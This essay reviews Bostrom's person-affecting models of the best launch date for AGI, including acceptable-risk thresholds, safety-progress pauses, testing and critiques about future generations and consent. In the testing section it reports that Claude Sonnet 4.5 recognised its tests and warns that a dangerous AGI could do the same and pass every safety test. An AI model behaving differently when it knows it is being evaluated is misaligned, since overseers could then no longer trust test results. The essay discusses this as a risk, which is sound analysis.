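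## Models that count the life-years of people alive today

The survival models count the next century as a success if humanity avoids every catastrophe, even though nearly everyone alive today will die during it. In 2026 Bostrom asked instead which launch date for AGI would be best for the people who already exist. Under this standard, which philosophers call person-affecting, extinction is terrible because it would cut short about eight billion lives, but the loss of future generations does not count.

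Under this standard, ordinary deaths are a reason to develop AGI sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, partly by finding treatments that reverse ageing. Binder had already pointed out, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

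### Where the 97% comes from

Suppose that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.) Suppose also that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, and someone who always faced that death rate would live about another 1,400 years on average.

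If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. More generally, if *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and a year of life afterwards is worth *q* times as much as a year now, the limit is 1 − *m*₁/(*qm*₀). If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

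The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. If it extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom considers an average of 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But nobody knows whether it could stop ageing or how soon.

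The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to about 25%.

### How long to wait

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Someone who can choose the date has a better option, which is to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If *p*(*t*) is the risk of launching at time *t*, the expected remaining life is

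(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the life people can expect before the launch. The part after it is the life they can expect afterwards, which they get only if they survive both the wait and the launch. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the risk at which it is best to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the remaining AI risk. This is nearly the same as Binder's *h*/(*h* + *k*), except that the ordinary death rate has replaced the background hazard.

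That replacement makes the optimal wait much shorter. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20%. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's model gave a wait of about 30 years.

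### Discounting, better lives and extra years that matter less

Bostrom then adds several refinements, one on top of another. The table shows the best delay in each version of the model, for different levels of AI risk today and different shares of the remaining risk removed each year.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, 10% removed | 50% risk, 10% removed | 50% risk, 1% removed | 80% risk, 1% removed |
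|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life also twice as good after AGI | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year, which many people probably don't.

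A better life after AGI is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With a 50% starting risk, 10% progress and 3% discounting, the best delay is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Even if life became infinitely good, the best delay would still be about 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In this version, doubling the discounted, quality-adjusted amount of life makes it only about 67% more valuable. Bostrom bases this on health economics research, which concerns lives of ordinary length and so is weak evidence about how people would value their thousandth year.

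The launch risk stays high even in this more cautious version. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%. With 1% progress, that chance is 47.9%. Faster research helps much more than a longer wait, since with 50% progress the launch risk would be only about 4%.

### A pause after AGI exists

In these versions, AGI is available immediately and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom next separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system. In his main scenarios, the remaining risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause would cut the risk by almost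 half.

Suppose AGI is five years away, the AI risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause before launch lasts 3.6 months, and the launch carries a risk of about 8%. If people can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch four years sooner at a risk of about 10.5%.

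Reaching AGI sooner brings forward the period of fastest safety progress, which is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the advice depends on the starting risk. If the starting risk is 80% in the same scenario, launching early gains nothing, and the best launch date is three years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

Bostrom assumes in his calculation that building AGI faster makes it more dangerous only by leaving fewer years for safety research. If rushed developers also make more mistakes, the case for speed before AGI is weaker and the case for a pause afterwards is stronger.

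The precise lengths of the pauses are not very reliable. Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's main table for this model, 32 last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed that safety progress would slow down. The calculation mostly shows that a pause should end once further waiting no longer helps much, and nobody yet knows when that would be.

### Tests that can change the date

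Setting the length of a pause in advance makes little sense if people can learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk when AGI first exists, and it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by another 20%, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at that moment.

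Under these rules, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10% yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a similar scenario with AGI available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the launch risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom finds that testing makes people better off in both cases, though by less than 3%.

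He warns that tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests also have to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests it was given, and a dangerous AGI that did the same could pass every time. People who launched it early because it passed would be worse off than if they had run no tests.

### How little depends on plagues, nanotechnology or hackers

Bostrom mentions bioweapons and other dangers as reasons to want superintelligence, but they have almost no effect on his results. If such threats raised the yearly death rate before AGI from 2.5% to 2.6%, and a successful AGI removed them, the highest risk of an AGI catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching would rise from 97.14% to 97.25%.

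The effect on timing is also small. With 10% safety progress in the simplest version of the model, the extra 0.1 points bring the best launch date forward by a little under four months. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 0.034% a year, brings it forward by less than six weeks. If a third of that risk could be removed only by AGI, the date moves forward by about two weeks.

Bostrom tried a much larger increase, in which the death rate doubles to 5% a year once AGI becomes possible. This would mean roughly 200 million extra deaths a year, and might happen if systems close to AGI spread new weapons or set off a major war. If AGI is available at once, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a 20% starting risk and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for an 80% risk. For a 50% risk, it stays at 1.3 years. He calls the effect fairly modest.

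Longer lives without AGI would greatly increase the best delay. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the 97% limit would fall only to 93%, but the best delay for a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to almost nine years. If medicine had already ended ageing and AGI could remove only a remaining 0.1% yearly risk of death, the best delay would be 29 years, almost the same as in Binder's model.

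Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch, and thinks they could come from AI short of AGI. One online commenter objected that he had treated this possibility in a side calculation instead of estimating its probability and including it in the main results. The objection is fair, because a 20-year-old today may benefit from half a century of medical progress before reaching old age.

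### Death rates that rise with age

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high for judging short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that everyone faces the same constant risk of death and lives another 40 years on average. Most people die old, so far fewer would die in the next few years than he assumes.

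This doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on average lifespans, but it changes the date considerably. With a realistic death rate that rises slowly as today's population ages, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. Other threats would then matter somewhat more, since an extra 0.1 points would bring the launch forward by most of a year, but ordinary death would still matter much more.

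People's interests also differ by age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after AGI. She loses no expected lifespan by waiting until she starts to age, though she may miss other benefits of AGI, and she gains from every reduction in the launch risk. An 85-year-old may have only a few years left to live. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time or less to lose.

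Some moral views give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that about 70 years is a full life and later years add little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He does so partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers are good evidence that old people value their lives, but they do not show that anyone would risk a young person's life to gain centuries.

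### Jones's model of growth and risk

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The risk accumulates the longer the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's models people face it once, at launch. Jones found that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner should tolerate much more total risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

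A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose being alive at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, and AI would multiply everyone's income by ten but might kill everyone. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the tenfold rise adds 2.3 units, and people should accept a risk of death of up to 28%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth could add only 1 unit, the tenfold rise adds 0.9 units and the acceptable risk falls to 13%.

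If the AI also doubles everyone's remaining lifespan, the acceptable risks rise to 64% and 57%. It then matters little how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, because most of the benefit comes from living longer. People who are already fairly comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth, so an argument for accepting a large risk of extinction has to rely mainly on medical benefits.

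### Leaving out future generations

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's standard is that it ignores future people. His own 2003 argument gave them so much weight that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could justify a very long delay. One critic of the new paper argued that, by its reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. If each of five generations accepted a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving all five.

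Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting standard correct by itself, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but hardly any would be indifferent to human extinction after the present generation.

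Bostrom's early dates depend on giving future generations almost no weight. One reader adapted the simplest model to people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the AI risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best date for people who care only about themselves is about nine years away, when the risk is 32%. Waiting 22 years would shorten their life expectancy by a tenth and reduce the risk to 16%.

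### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

The same reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as killing 97% of people for certain and letting the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

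Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching at any risk below that raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. His later models take more into account. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that kills 97% of people also produces extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people think is bad in itself.

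These replies only weaken the comparison. A developer who launches a system that it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress. The reader also pointed out that the objection does not depend on the 97% figure. In the simplest model, launching at a 32% risk is equivalent to killing 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The only real difference in the gamble's favour is that it treats everyone equally, which is a small improvement because everyone dies if it fails.

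### What people want, and who decides

Life-years also leave out much of what living people care about. Commenters mentioned wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for children, which favours waiting, and concern for ageing parents, which favours speed, may roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better, and said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

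That last reply is a large concession. If living people want humanity to continue, ignoring its future also ignores their interests, so the results no longer show what is best for them.

The mathematician Haggstrom makes this criticism more sharply in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He expects that most people would reject the idea of risking death in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, even if the risk were only 1%. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a believable one. Someone could reply that people are confused about what is good for them, but he considers it unacceptable paternalism to risk everyone's life on that basis.

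Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone to agree may be too much to ask, because it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He fears that policymakers will use the paper as a reason to hurry, and that Bostrom can then disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view.

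Replying to a similar complaint from another critic, Bostrom said his surgery analogy leaves the final decision with the patient, and that analysing the options can help whoever has to choose. He admitted that people might quote the paper misleadingly. The paper says it does not support any particular policy.

A company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, unlike a patient who agrees to surgery and risks only her own. This difference matters even if people care only about their own lifespans, because the best launch date for an 85-year-old could be decades too early for a 20-year-old, and neither can choose a date for herself alone. It is still reasonable to study the choice without settling who should make it.
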